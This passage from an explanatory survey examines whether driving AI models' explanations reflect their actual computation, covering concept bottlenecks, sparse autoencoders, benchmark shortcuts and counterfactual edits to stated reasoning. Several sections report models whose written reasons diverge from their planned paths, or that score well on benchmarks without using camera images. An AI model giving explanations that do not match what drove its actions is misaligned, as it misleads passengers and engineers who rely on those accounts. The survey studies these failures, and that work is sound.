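"Approaching stopped vehicle" was ungrounded by the definitions used for sentences, since no vehicle was there, but it could still be faithful. A commentator trained to describe the road would probably have mentioned the cone, as the driver did. To confirm the explanation, an engineer could hold its score at zero and check whether CW-Net then chose to drive past.

In the last test, the car stopped every time it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver took this to mean that the planner had detected the cyclist and decided to stop. The concept scores indicated that the planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist at all. MIT News reports that its planned trajectory would have caused a collision, and that the car stopped only because emergency braking took over when it got too close. After learning this, the driver became more cautious around the cyclist.

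Removing the cyclist and watching the car would have been misleading here. Without the cyclist, the emergency system would not have braked and the car would have driven on. An engineer might then have concluded that the planner was responding to the cyclist, when only the emergency system was.

However, displaying the planned trajectory would also have exposed this fault, because the trajectory ran into the cyclist. The concept scores added a likely reason for the fault. That reason still needed checking, because a classifier with 77% recall misses about a quarter of the cases in which a concept is present, and the low score for "close to cyclist" might have been such a miss. Tomov says follow-up analyses confirmed that the backup system had done the braking.

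Kenny and colleagues also ran an online study with 120 people. MIT News describes larger online studies based on real driving in Las Vegas, in which CW-Net's explanations significantly improved people's predictions of what the car would do. But online participants don't have to watch the road while they read the explanations. The Rundown AI's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026) notes that drivers in the road tests needed time to read the probabilities, and that researchers still have to show that drivers get the information early enough to intervene reliably.

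### What a score can carry besides its name

MIT News and Tomov both call CW-Net's explanations "causally faithful". In one sense this follows from the design, since the reward layer receives only concept scores, which therefore determine the car's path. The sentences Alpamayo-R1 writes have no such guarantee, because its action expert can bypass them and use the images.

However, the guarantee covers only the scores, not whether their labels describe them accurately. Each score is a continuous number computed from the latents, and training can make it carry information unrelated to its label. Researchers call this concept leakage.

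Suppose the simplified planner has a third concept, "close to cyclist", with a weight of −50. It is driving past a parked van on a street with no pedestrian and no cyclist. The cyclist score is 0.02 for the braking path and 0.04 for the steady one, because during training the classifier came to give slightly higher values to paths that pass vans quickly. The rewards are now

$$0.7 - 50 \times 0.02 = -0.3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1.0 - 50 \times 0.04 = -1.0$$

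so the car brakes. Without the cyclist term, the rewards would have been 0.7 and 1.0, and it would have driven on. The "close to cyclist" score really did cause the braking, but it did so by carrying information about the van. A driver looking at the display would see a 2% or 4% chance of a cyclist and conclude that cyclists had nothing to do with it.

Leakage may be happening in CW-Net. Kenny and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.94 to 0.95 for the part that ranks trajectories, even though the concepts it relies on have a precision of 23%. Such accurate ranking would be surprising if the concept scores conveyed only what their names suggest, and did so that unreliably. Leakage would explain the difference, but the ranking could also be this accurate without it. For example, a score of 0.6 for an absent cyclist counts as an error when measuring precision, but it may still rank the candidate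 paths correctly, since all of them pass through the same scene.

An engineer could test for leakage by rounding every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the reward layer, or by replacing the scores with the correct labels. If the car then drove much worse, the exact scores must have carried information that the labels didn't. Rounding also discards legitimate information about the classifier's confidence, so a fairer test would be to replace the scores with smooth values that depend only on the labelled facts, such as the distance to the cyclist.

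Leakage is most likely when the list of concepts leaves out something that matters for driving. If no concept covers a half-hidden pedestrian, but the network still has to copy a planner that brakes for one, training will push information about the pedestrian into whichever scores can carry it. Adding concepts helps, but someone has to identify the missing ones first.

### Finding features that nobody named in advance

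Sparse autoencoders discover features in a network's own representation, whereas concept bottlenecks, the family to which CW-Net belongs, make the network predict through concepts that people have chosen beforehand. LLNL, a US national laboratory, illustrates the contrast with a picture of a cat, for which a sparse autoencoder discovers features such as fur, pointed ears and whiskers.

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to driving in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*. They built a small driving model for the purpose, with one front camera and no language. The model keeps its plan in a single list of 384 numbers. The list starts with only the route command and the last four seconds of the car's motion, and four successive blocks then add information from the image. From the final list, the model produces 50 candidate trajectories and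 selects the one with the lowest predicted error. The list is a good place to look for the reasons behind the model's plan, because any camera information that affects the candidates has to pass through it.

The numbers in the list are hard to read one by one. A single number often responds to several unrelated things, probably because networks store more concepts than they have numbers for. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a combination of a few features. With $\tilde{x}$ for the list after rescaling, it computes

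$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\tilde{x},\,k)\big) \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

The first matrix, $W_{\text{enc}}$, gives each of 384 possible features a value. TopK keeps the $k = 24$ largest and sets the others to zero, and ReLU removes any negative values that remain. The second matrix, $W_{\text{dec}}$, approximates the original list from those 24 features, and training reduces the difference between $\hat{x}$ and $\tilde{x}$. Nobody specifies what a feature should mean, so researchers work that out afterwards by looking at the scenes in which the feature is active.

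Gagvani and colleagues first looked for groups of features that tend to be active together. They set aside features that were almost never active or were active in most scenes, and found four groups among the remaining 258. One group was active when the car was stopped or driving slowly with a command to go straight, another when it was going straight at high speed, and the other two in left and right turns. By assigning each scene to its most active group, they recovered the route command with 98.3% accuracy.

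The route command is one of the model's inputs, and so is the car's recent motion, which contains its speed. The groups therefore show that the features are sensibly organised, but not that any of them depend on the road.

A separate experiment measured how much they do. Gagvani and colleagues took 9,000 images and ran each one with three route commands and two artificial motion histories, one for a stopped car and one for a car moving steadily at 5.96 m/s. This gave 54,000 sets of features, and they calculated how much of the variation came from each input:

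| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with route, motion or both | 18.5% |
| Route command alone | 26.1% |
| Past motion alone | 24.0% |
| Route and motion in combination | 16.9% |

An effect of the image alone stays the same whatever the route and motion. A combined effect might be a feature that responds to a red light only when the car is moving. Altogether, about a third of the variation involves the image, and the other two thirds would remain if the model ignored the differences between streets. This fits the worry that driving models rely heavily on motion priors.

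The 14.3%, however, depends on which inputs the researchers chose to vary. They compared a stopped car with one at the median speed of the moving cars in their data. If the two speeds had been closer, the share due to motion would probably have been smaller and the image's share larger. A small share of the variation can also matter a great deal. A feature active only when someone steps in front of the car would add almost nothing to the total variation over 9,000 images, yet it could make the car stop.

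### From a feature to the brakes

Gagvani and colleagues looked for features that respond to particular things on the road by editing 615 scenes with an image generator while keeping the route and motion fixed. They concentrated on four kinds of edit: turning green lights red (193 scenes), turning red lights green (95), adding a pedestrian (145) and adding a stop sign (46). In one scene, turning a light red caused large changes in a handful of features, and the selected path changed from driving ahead to a full stop. Some edits failed, including one in which the generator added an oddly placed stop sign and deleted some parked cars.

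A feature that responds to a red light doesn't necessarily make the car brake. The researchers tested this by steering, which means changing a feature by hand and running the rest of the model on the result. With $z_i$ for the feature's value, $s_i$ for its typical scale and $\alpha$ for the strength of the push, the new value is

$$z_i' = \max(0,\; z_i + \alpha s_i)$$

Some features work well as controls. Turning up the best one for braking increased braking in every scene tested, by 0.7 standard deviations on average. The researchers found it by ranking all the features by their control over braking, so it isn't typical.

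The critical test compares the two results. If certain features make the model brake at red lights, they should become more active when the light turns red and increase braking when someone turns them up. The two effects had the same direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected from guessing, and their correlation was 0.172. A feature's response to the edit therefore accounts for only about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking (0.172 squared). Gagvani and colleagues describe the alignment as positive but moderate, though "weak" would be more accurate than "moderate".

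This may partly be a fault of the method. If a red light changes ten features that produce braking only in combination, turning them up one at a time will miss the effect, just as removing one of two redundant objects from a street does. Imperfect image edits also add noise. A more direct experiment would turn the light red, hold the suspected features at their earlier values, and check whether the car still brakes. If it drove on, that would show that the light causes braking through those features.

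The features also have a practical use. Gagvani and colleagues trained a small add-on network to correct the model's choice among its 50 candidates. With the features as input, it reduced the ADE against human driving by 3.44%, or about 5 cm on an average error of 1.40 m. The same add-on achieved 80% of that improvement when given the original list of numbers instead. Most of the useful information was therefore available without the sparse autoencoder, though the autoencoder made it somewhat easier to use. All of these results come from open-loop tests.

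### Turning internal states back into sentences

Few passengers would want to read a list of 24 active features. In *Hint-AD*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to keep the convenience of language while tying it to the driving model's internal results. They connected a language model to UniAD and a similar system, VAD. The language model receives the driving model's intermediate results, including the tracked objects, their predicted motion and the planned path.

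During training, the language model also has to answer questions about the driving model's internal states: how many objects of each type the driving model has detected, where a particular object is, how fast it is moving, and which points the planned path goes through. The correct answer is whatever the driving model computed, even if it is wrong, whereas training usually rewards a description for matching the road. If the driving model had missed the pedestrian by the van, the language model would learn to leave the pedestrian out.

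The connection greatly improved performance on some tasks. When Ding and colleagues removed the tracking data, the score for describing individual objects fell from 342.6 to 120.3 on a measure of similarity to human descriptions. Without the planned path, accuracy at naming the driving command fell from 83.0% to 79.1%. They also report that the connected language model agreed with the driving model's own results much more closely than a language model without access to those results.

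The sentences are therefore good evidence of what the driving model detected and planned, but weaker evidence of why it planned that path. The language model's input can show that a pedestrian is present without showing whether the planner used that fact. The method also depends on a driving model with readable intermediate results. Ding and colleagues say the design would have to change for a network that has only unlabelled latents.

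### What a wrong explanation does to a passenger

People who want explanations tied to the computation often argue that a misleading explanation is worse than none. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) measured part of this harm in *What Did My Car Say*. They showed 232 people short simulated drives in which the car drove correctly and explained its actions in speech and text. Each person watched nine drives in three versions that differed only in the explanation. When the car slowed for a pedestrian, the accurate version was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version gave the wrong reason, a cyclist. The third also gave the wrong action: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

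| Average rating, 0 to 10 | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Participants also chose between relying on the car and taking control. They relied on the car about 37% of the time when the explanation was accurate, 24% when the reason was wrong, and 16% when both the stated action and the reason were wrong. Confidence fell by about another half point when the wrong action would have caused a crash if the car had carried it out.

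Participants' confidence in the driving fell even though the driving was identical, which surprised Kaufman and colleagues. But the participants may have been reasoning well. If the same network produces a car's words and its steering, then calling a pedestrian a cyclist is some evidence that the network has misidentified what is on the road, and a passenger has reason to worry about the next street. The inference fails if a separate system produces the words.

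The size of the effect is probably due in part to the study's design. Each person saw the same drive three times with different explanations, which drew attention to the errors. The participants were also young, with an average age under 24, and many were students.

Anyone watching the road could catch these errors. The cyclist test on Motional's car shows a more dangerous kind. The explanation "Stopping for a cyclist" would have matched everything the safety driver could see and raised their confidence in a planner that was heading for the cyclist. Kaufman and colleagues cite earlier work in which non-experts tended to miss wrong explanations and believe the system anyway.

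A display like CW-Net's would make many errors of the kind people notice. With a precision of 23%, it would often show stopped vehicles and cyclists on empty stretches of road, and passengers would probably trust the car less as a result. That loss of trust would be justified when the planner really was acting on a vehicle that wasn't there.

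## Do the answers describe what the cameras show?

A driving model's answer about the van scene can be right without being grounded in the camera images. "Slow down, a pedestrian may step out from behind the van" is sensible advice beside almost any parked van, and a language model could give it without seeing any images. Similarly, some planners do well on recorded drives without images.

Researchers test this by checking whether a model's answers score lower without the images. Most have tested vision-language models (VLMs) rather than complete driving models. VLMs take in images and text but output only text.

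### How LingoQA scores an answer

*LingoQA* (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces a dataset of about 420,000 questions and answers on 28,000 short clips from Wayve's cars. Driving operators described moments when the car changed its behavior, annotators described three half-hour drives in detail, and OpenAI's language models turned these notes into questions and answers. The test set has 500 human-written questions, each with two correct answers. The questions cover what the car is doing and why, what deserves attention, where things are and how many there are.

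People can word a correct answer in many ways, so the benchmark comes with its own judge. Lingo-Judge is a small language model that reads the question, a person's answer and the tested model's answer, and estimates the probability $F$ that the tested model is right. It does this for both human answers and keeps the higher figure:

$$S = \max_{j \in \{0,1\}} F(\text{model's answer},\ \text{human answer}_j)$$

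If the model's answer gets 0.3 against "a parked van" and 0.9 against "someone waiting to cross", its score is 0.9.

The judge's verdicts matched people's on 95% of the answers held back from its training. Across 17 models, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.95 with human ratings, compared with 0.84 for BLEU, an older measure that counts shared phrases. Its score for a particular model can still be badly wrong. It gave Fuyu 45.4%, while human raters gave it 17.7%, and Marcu and colleagues explain that long, incorrect answers can get high marks. The judge also compares each answer with a person's without receiving the video, so its scores can't show whether the model used the images.

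At publication, people scored 96.6% and OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 59.6%. People shown one frame instead of five scored 81.8%, partly because they mistook parked cars for traffic and miscounted pedestrians and motorcyclists.

A language model trained on LingoQA's questions and answers scored 38.8% without receiving any images, while Wayve's own model scored 33.6% with images but without that training. Learning which answers people usually give, and in what style, helped more than the images did.

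### What a blind model can score

Suppose a test has the question "Is the kerb clear?" for 1,000 streets. The correct answer is "yes" for 800 and "no" for the other 200, where there is a pedestrian at the kerb. A model that receives no images and always answers "yes" scores 80%, but misses the pedestrian on all 200 of those streets. If it answered "yes" at random 80% of the time, it would score only 68% on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so training that rewards correct answers pushes a model without images towards always answering "yes".

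Two models that do receive the images might compare with it like this:

| Model | Correct when the answer is "yes" | Correct when it is "no" | Overall | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, always "yes" | 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| Model A | 90% | 65% | 85% | 77.5% |
| Model B | 98% | 33% | 85% | 65.5% |

Models A and B have the same overall score, but A finds 130 of the 200 pedestrians and B finds 66. Their scores differ if we average the two columns or test on equal numbers of "yes" and "no" streets.

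Real tests have this problem. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reports that "going straight" is the correct answer to 78.6% of DriveLM's multiple-choice questions about what the car will do next. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tested six small open models on yes-or-no questions about bad weather. PaliGemma and SmolVLM both scored 66.7% overall. PaliGemma was about equally accurate whether the correct answer was "yes" or "no", but SmolVLM got 85.8% right when it was "no" and only 43.8% when it was "yes".

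### Taking the images away

Xie and colleagues built a benchmark called DriveBench from 200 DriveLM frames, chosen to make the answers more balanced. It has 1,261 questions about what is on the road, what will happen next, what the car should do and what it will do. They put these questions to 12 VLMs, including two trained specifically on driving. They then damaged the images in 15 ways, such as adding fog, water drops or motion blur, or removing one camera's view, and finally replaced the images with solid black.

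Damaging the images lowered people's scores more than those of most models. On predicting the car's behavior, people's average score fell from 69.5 to 54.1, while OpenAI's GPT-4o's fell from 45.4 to 44.3. GPT-4o's advice on what the car should do still scored 73.2 out of 100 with black images, compared with 75.8 with clear ones.

GPT-3.5, another language model, gave these marks, and it rewarded good explanations as well as correct answers. Multiple-choice accuracy is a stricter measure. These are the results for questions about how a particular object is moving, where random guessing would get about 33% and people got 93.3%:

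| Model | Clear images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (7 billion parameters) | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (72 billion) | 60.0% | 23.5% |

GPT-4o did far better than chance without any images. The questions name a camera and give the object's coordinates in the image, and Xie and colleagues think models use these to guess how the object is moving. Because these clues are in the questions, balancing the answers doesn't remove them.

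However, the models differ too much to conclude that VLMs in general ignore images. Three of the six lost at least 20 points. Phi-3 and the larger Qwen2-VL scored well below random guessing, perhaps because they declined to answer some questions, which is the right response to a black image. GPT-4o's equal scores don't prove that it ignored the clear images, since it may have got different questions right each time. Comparing its answers question by question would show whether it did.

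Some models can recognise a damaged image but don't mention the damage unless asked. The smaller Qwen2-VL correctly identified the kind of weather effect spoiling the image 76.7% of the time when asked directly. When the researchers named the damage in their questions, several models began replying that they couldn't tell, and LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell by about 20 points on average. If the question doesn't mention the damage, an engineer may get a fluent answer and no warning that the camera has failed.

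A model's driving can depend on the camera images even if its answers don't. *Lost in Fog* (2026) added noise to the camera images of Alpamayo-R1 and found that its average displacement error (ADE) rose steadily, by 0.0048 m per unit of noise, or 24 cm at 50 units.

### Scores that reward the wording

Many studies score answers by how many words they share with a reference answer. One common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest run of words that appears in both answers in the same order, allowing gaps. With $L$ for the length of that run, and $m$ and $n$ for the lengths of the two answers, a simple version is

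$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

Suppose the reference answer for the van scene is "The pedestrian in front of the van is about to cross", which has 11 words. A model that wrongly answers "The pedestrian in front of the van is not about to cross" shares all 11 and scores 22/23, or 0.96. One that answers "Someone may step out past the parked vehicle", which is closer in meaning, shares only "the" and scores 2/19, or 0.11.

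A model trained on a dataset's answers learns their phrasing, so it benefits most from scoring that compares wording with those answers. On DriveBench's prediction questions, DriveLM's own model scored far higher than the others on ROUGE-L, but lower than GPT-4o and the larger Qwen2-VL when GPT-3.5 graded the answers. Xie and colleagues conclude that it had mostly learned the answer template.

Using a language model to grade the answers helps if it is given enough information about the scene. In one example, GPT-3.5 scored an answer 86 out of 100 when it had only the marking scheme and the correct answer. It scored the same answer 65 when it also had the question, and 60 when it had a description of the object as well.

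### Checking answers against the sensors

Questions about distance and position are harder to answer from general knowledge, and lidar measurements can provide the correct answers. *NuScenes-SpatialQA* (Tian, Mao and colleagues, 2025) generated about 3.5 million questions from nuScenes in this way. When asked which of two objects was further left, or which was in front, LLaVA-1.6 and Llama 3.2 were right between 49.8% and 51.5% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed at random.

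For questions that ask for a number, Tian and colleagues accept any answer within 25% of the true value. The pedestrian in the van scene is 17 m away, so any answer from 12.75 to 21.25 m would count as correct. At a steady 5 m per second, the car would cover the shorter distance in 2.6 seconds and the longer in 4.3, so an answer can pass and still be too imprecise to plan with. The benchmark also leaves out partly hidden objects, so it wouldn't include this pedestrian.

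*Do LiDAR Language Models Really Understand Spatio-temporal Relationships?* (2026) applies the same idea to language models that use lidar data instead of camera images. It has 10,000 questions, most of them about whether an object is present, where it is, which object is nearest and how things are moving. It excludes objects the laser never hit, so a model doesn't lose marks for missing something its sensor couldn't detect.

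Gangisetty and colleagues used nuScenes labels too, but they also tested whether answers change when the scene does. They added fog, rain or snow to street images taken in clear weather and asked the same questions about driving. The six models changed 29% of their answers on average, from 13% for Moondream to 39% for PaliGemma. A low figure suggests that a model isn't using the weather in the image, but a high figure isn't necessarily good, because some answers should stay the same and a changed answer may be wrong.

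Five of the models got only 37% to 52% of the questions right when "not" was added, although they usually gave consistent answers when a question was merely reworded. A model that tends to answer "yes" will do so both when asked if the driver should stop and when asked if the driver should not stop. Qwen2.5-VL got 73% right, despite being a small model.

### What training on measured answers changes

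Motional (2026), the company that tested CW-Net in its cars, announced the release of the nuReasoning dataset in September. In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each, in which something unusual made the car brake, yield, stop or change lanes. They computed the answers about distance, speed and position from lidar tracks and maps.

The reasons given for the car's decisions have a weaker basis. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted them with access to the path the car later took, and human experts agreed with 84.7% of the drafts and corrected the rest. Huang and colleagues describe the reasons as explanations of observed decisions, not a record of what the driver intended, and acknowledge that hindsight may have affected them.

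These are some of the results on questions about geometry:

| Model | Choosing an option | Estimating a number | Locating an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.2% | 3.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-VL, before training on nuReasoning | 41.2% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-VL, after training | 92.0% | 37.1% | 46.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a leading model in early 2026, showed a good deal of knowledge about road scenes but could rarely give an object's distance or exact position. Developers often respond to the poor results from 2023 and 2025 by saying that newer models are better, but Gemini's score can't be compared directly with GPT-4V's on LingoQA because the questions are different.

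Their second reply, that models need training on grounded labels, has better support. After such training, an open model with 8 billion parameters went from almost never locating an object correctly to doing so nearly half the time, so training can improve VLMs' spatial answers. Predicting movement remained much harder. Even after training, the best model almost never predicted an object's path over five seconds with an average error within 1 m.

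Some of the improvement may come from learning patterns in the test, as happened with the blind model on LingoQA. Every nuReasoning clip contains something that changed the car's behavior, so a model could learn to expect a hazard without using the images. That might help it choose between "safe" and "unsafe", but would help much less with predicting an object's coordinates, which differ from street to street. Running the trained models on black images would show how much of each score depends on the cameras.

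The same training also improved driving. Huang and colleagues' planner scored 65.0 out of 100 in open-loop tests when trained only on paths, and 73.1 when also trained on all three kinds of reasoning label (spatial, decision and counterfactual). It wrote no text during these tests. Two other versions were trained separately on the decision labels. One scored 70.9 without writing its reasons, and the other wrote them first, scored 70.2 and took about 8.5 times as long. For this planner, the benefit seems to have come from learning about reasons, not from writing them while driving.

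### Making the model point to its evidence

Developers can also require an answer to refer to part of the image, as Wayve did with "show and tell". Tang and colleagues describe RIV-CoT, a system that copies the parts of the image it selects as relevant into its written reasoning.

The words beside a correct cut-out could still come from patterns learned in training rather than from the image, so an engineer should also edit the object out of the image and ask again. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* found that some driving models can stop mentioning an object in their stated reasoning once it has been removed from the images.

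In *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026), the driving model turns the output of its own object detectors into short factual sentences, which the language model reads before it states a decision. These facts also rule out some decisions, such as keeping speed when the stop line at a red light is close. A vision-language model checked the training data for sentences that contradicted the scene, invented an object or omitted one, and people checked a sample.

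As with Hint-AD, this bases the words on what the detectors found, which may differ from what is on the road. If the detectors miss the half-hidden pedestrian, the model may keep the car at the same speed, but an engineer who reads the facts afterwards can see that the pedestrian was missing from them.

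## Does the planned path depend on the stated reasons?

A driving model can write reasons based on the images without using those reasons to drive. Tang and colleagues point out that this can easily happen in some designs, which generate the text and the trajectory from the same visual features but don't make the trajectory depend on the text. The reasoning can therefore be coherent without affecting the trajectory.

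To find out whether a model uses its reasons when it plans, some researchers retrain it without its images, reasons or motion priors. Others edit a trained model's text just before it plans.

### A driver trained without images

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 driving moments from nuPlan, Motional's collection of recorded drives. Each moment includes pictures from eight cameras, the motion priors as text, a written explanation, and the path the human driver took over the next three seconds. GPT-4.1 wrote the explanations using the labelled objects, lanes and traffic lights, as well as the driver's later path. Reviewers checked about 5,000 of the samples and found only two that needed rewriting.

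DriveMind keeps each kind of information in a separate block, so researchers can delete one and leave the rest alone. Song and colleagues trained several copies of Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, on different combinations of blocks. They tested each copy on 200 scenarios of each of 14 types. These are the scores out of 100 for planning three seconds ahead:

| What the model had | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
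|---|---|---|
| Images, motion priors and reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Images and motion priors | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Motion priors only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and reasoning, with speed and route but no past motion | 82.82 | 87.93 |
| Images and reasoning, with route only | 57.70 | 81.32 |
| Images and reasoning, no motion priors | 54.56 | 79.19 |

The model with neither images nor reasoning did as well as the one with both. Song and colleagues got the same result with a different base model, LLaVA-1.6, which scored 93.03 without images or reasoning and 92.22 with them. In the hardest group of scenarios, which included turns and lane changes, the model without either scored slightly higher than the one with both (91.53 against 91.31). It also scored higher in scenes where the car waits for a pedestrian to cross (90.81 against 90.14), although it had no way of detecting a pedestrian.

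### Why the last few seconds of motion are enough

Cars rarely change speed or direction sharply within three seconds. Suppose a driver is travelling at a steady speed and starts to brake, with deceleration $a$, just as the prediction begins. A model that predicts constant speed will be wrong after $t$ seconds by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,t^2$$

If a driver brakes gently at 1 m/s² with no earlier sign of braking, a prediction that assumes constant speed is off by 4.5 m after three seconds. Usually the driver has already begun to slow, which would show up in DriveMind's motion priors because they cover the previous three seconds. The route information also includes the coordinates of the next stretch of road, so a blind model can work out roughly where to steer.

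nuPlan's open-loop score forgives errors of this size. It counts a prediction as a miss only if it strays more than 6 m from the human path at some point in the three seconds. A drive scores zero if more than 30% of its predictions miss. Otherwise, the score depends on whether the average distance errors stay below 8 m and the average heading errors below 0.8 radians (about 46 degrees). In the van scene, the braking path and the steady path are 3 m apart after three seconds. A model that planned to drive on at a steady speed would therefore lose no points at that moment, even if the human driver was braking for the pedestrian.

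The blind model's ADE was also as good as the full model's (0.32 m against 0.33 m), so the lenient score isn't the whole explanation. But these averages cover mostly routine driving. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) searched the nuScenes recordings for moments when a car was still approaching a stationary obstacle in its path at speed. They found only a handful, since human drivers usually avoid that situation. A model could respond badly to every such obstacle without it showing in an average.

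Closed-loop tests should be harder for a blind model, because the motion history comes from its own driving and it can no longer copy a human's braking. In this test, though, the other road users followed their recorded paths and didn't react to the car. Collision rates were also close, at 2.45% for the blind model and 2.15% for the full one. The difference is about eight collisions in 2,800 scenarios, which could easily be due to chance.

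Without motion priors, the models received only pictures of the present moment, which don't show how fast the car is moving. A model without that information can't tell whether the car is travelling at 5 or 10 m/s, and would plan badly even if it used the pictures perfectly. Low scores such as 54.56 therefore show only that a planner needs the car's speed. The blind model's 92.92 is more informative, because it shows that training on these recordings does little to make a network use the cameras for planning.

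### A swapped decision and a look at attention

Equal scores after training don't show whether a particular model's plan depends on its stated reasons, so Song and colleagues also intervened on the finished model. Each piece of reasoning in DriveMind ends in an overall driving decision. They let the model write its reasoning, replaced this decision with an incompatible one from another scene, and then let the model plan. Its open-loop score fell from 92.56 to 92.39. When they instead replaced the images with those of a contradictory scene, it scored 92.36.

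Neither change affected the score much, but the score is not very sensitive to changes in the path. A swapped decision could move the path by 2 or 3 m in many scenes and barely change the score. Testing whether the text affects the path requires comparing the paths planned before and after a change with each other, rather than with the human driver's path.

Song and colleagues also looked at attention, the mechanism by which each new token draws on earlier ones. For every token of the trajectory, the network assigns weights to all the tokens before it. The share that goes to one source $M$, such as the images, is

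$$G_M = \frac{\sum_{j \in M} \bar a_j}{\sum_{j} \bar a_j}$$

where $\bar a_j$ is the attention that the whole trajectory gives to token $j$, averaged over the parts of a layer that compute attention in parallel. In the final layer of a model that had also had reinforcement learning, the shares were:

| Source | While writing the reasoning | While writing the trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 11.52% | 1.82% |
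| Motion priors | 10.36% | 26.97% |
| The model's own reasoning | – | 19.37% |

Most of the remaining attention went to other text. The reasoning received more than ten times as much attention as the images, and almost three quarters as much as the motion priors. Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning and the planning are almost entirely disconnected, which is a stronger claim than these shares support.

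Attention shares can't prove the opposite either. A token contributes its attention weight multiplied by the value it carries. An image token with a weight of 0.02 and a value of 10 would contribute 0.2, while a motion token with a weight of 0.27 and a value of 0.5 would contribute 0.135, despite having more than 13 times the attention. Information can also reach the plan indirectly. The model may pick up a pedestrian from the image while writing its reasoning, then use the word "pedestrian" while planning. The image would have shaped the path, but the attention in the final step would go to the text. Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, prefer to change the input and watch the output, because an intervention can show a cause and attention shows only a correlation.

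### Giving the model a false history

Song and colleagues' own interventions on the motion priors are more convincing than their attention shares. In one, they told the model that the car was drifting sideways at a fraction $\delta$ of its speed, and left the images alone. They then compared how far the end of the path moved with how far a car would drift at that rate:

$$\mathrm{RID} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\lVert p_i - \tilde p_i \rVert}{\delta\, v_i\, T}$$

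Here $p_i$ and $\tilde p_i$ are the end points before and after the change in scene $i$, $v_i$ is the car's speed and $T$ is the length of the plan, three seconds. RID stands for "relative intervention degree". At 5 m per second, a drift of 10% is 0.5 m per second, or 1.5 m by the end of the plan. A model that moved its end point by 1.5 m would score 1, and one that used the lane markings to steer back would score less.

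The reinforcement-trained model scored 1.00 for a drift of 2% and 2.17 for a drift of 10%. A 10% drift would put the car in the van scene about 3.3 m to the side, roughly the width of a lane. GPT-4o, which the researchers had not trained to drive, scored 1.35 for the 10% drift.

A planner should respond somewhat to a report of sideways motion, since a car that is actually sliding will end up somewhere else, and a still image can't show that a reported speed is wrong. Shifting the path by twice the drift is much harder to justify. In one example, the car was waiting at a red light with pedestrians nearby. The model generated the correct instruction to stay put, but its planned path swerved to the side.

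Song and colleagues also mirrored the car's past path, so that a history of moving left became a history of moving right. The text still contained correct reasons for a left turn, based on the unchanged images, but the planned path followed the mirrored history and turned right. They found this contradiction in every output they inspected.

The paper's explanation is the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, current training makes reasoning a by-product of the network rather than a step that carries information about the scene to the plan. Planning relies instead on the motion priors, which predict the recorded path so well that training never forces the network to find anything better. In the paper's experiments, rewarding good paths through reinforcement learning did not restore the link between reasoning and planning.

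The hypothesis fits their models well, but these were general-purpose networks that the researchers had adapted to driving, and most had 7 billion parameters. NVIDIA built the training data for *Alpamayo-R1* to tie each stated reason to a specific driving decision, so one might hope that its planned path depends more on its stated reasons.

### Editing what a finished model has written

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, by Manalu, Wazir and colleagues at KAIST, tests four published VLAs: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. The KAIST researchers object that Song and colleagues compared models with different training, and so couldn't tell whether one fixed model's path depends on what it has written. Their criticism is fair for the table of scores, but they overlook the swapped-decision test.

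The KAIST team let each model write its reasoning, changed the text, and had the model plan from the changed version with the same images, motion priors and random numbers. They used five edits. For the van scene, the edits might look like this:

| Edit | "Yield to the pedestrian in front of the van" becomes |
|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing |
| Filler | A row of dots of the same length |
| Mistake | "Speed up, since the pedestrian has already crossed" |
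| Negate | "There is no need to yield; keep the current speed" |
| Swap | "Nudge left to pass the roadworks", from another scene |

A path may shift a little whenever the words change, even if their meaning stays the same. To allow for this, Manalu and colleagues also had a language model paraphrase each original text. With $a_{\text{self}}$ for the path the model plans from its own words, $a_T$ for the path after edit $T$, and $\mathcal{D}$ for the distance between two paths, the effect of the meaning in scene $s$ is

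$$\Delta_T(s) = \mathcal{D}\big(a_T(s),\, a_{\text{self}}(s)\big) - \mathcal{D}\big(a_{\text{paraphrase}}(s),\, a_{\text{self}}(s)\big)$$

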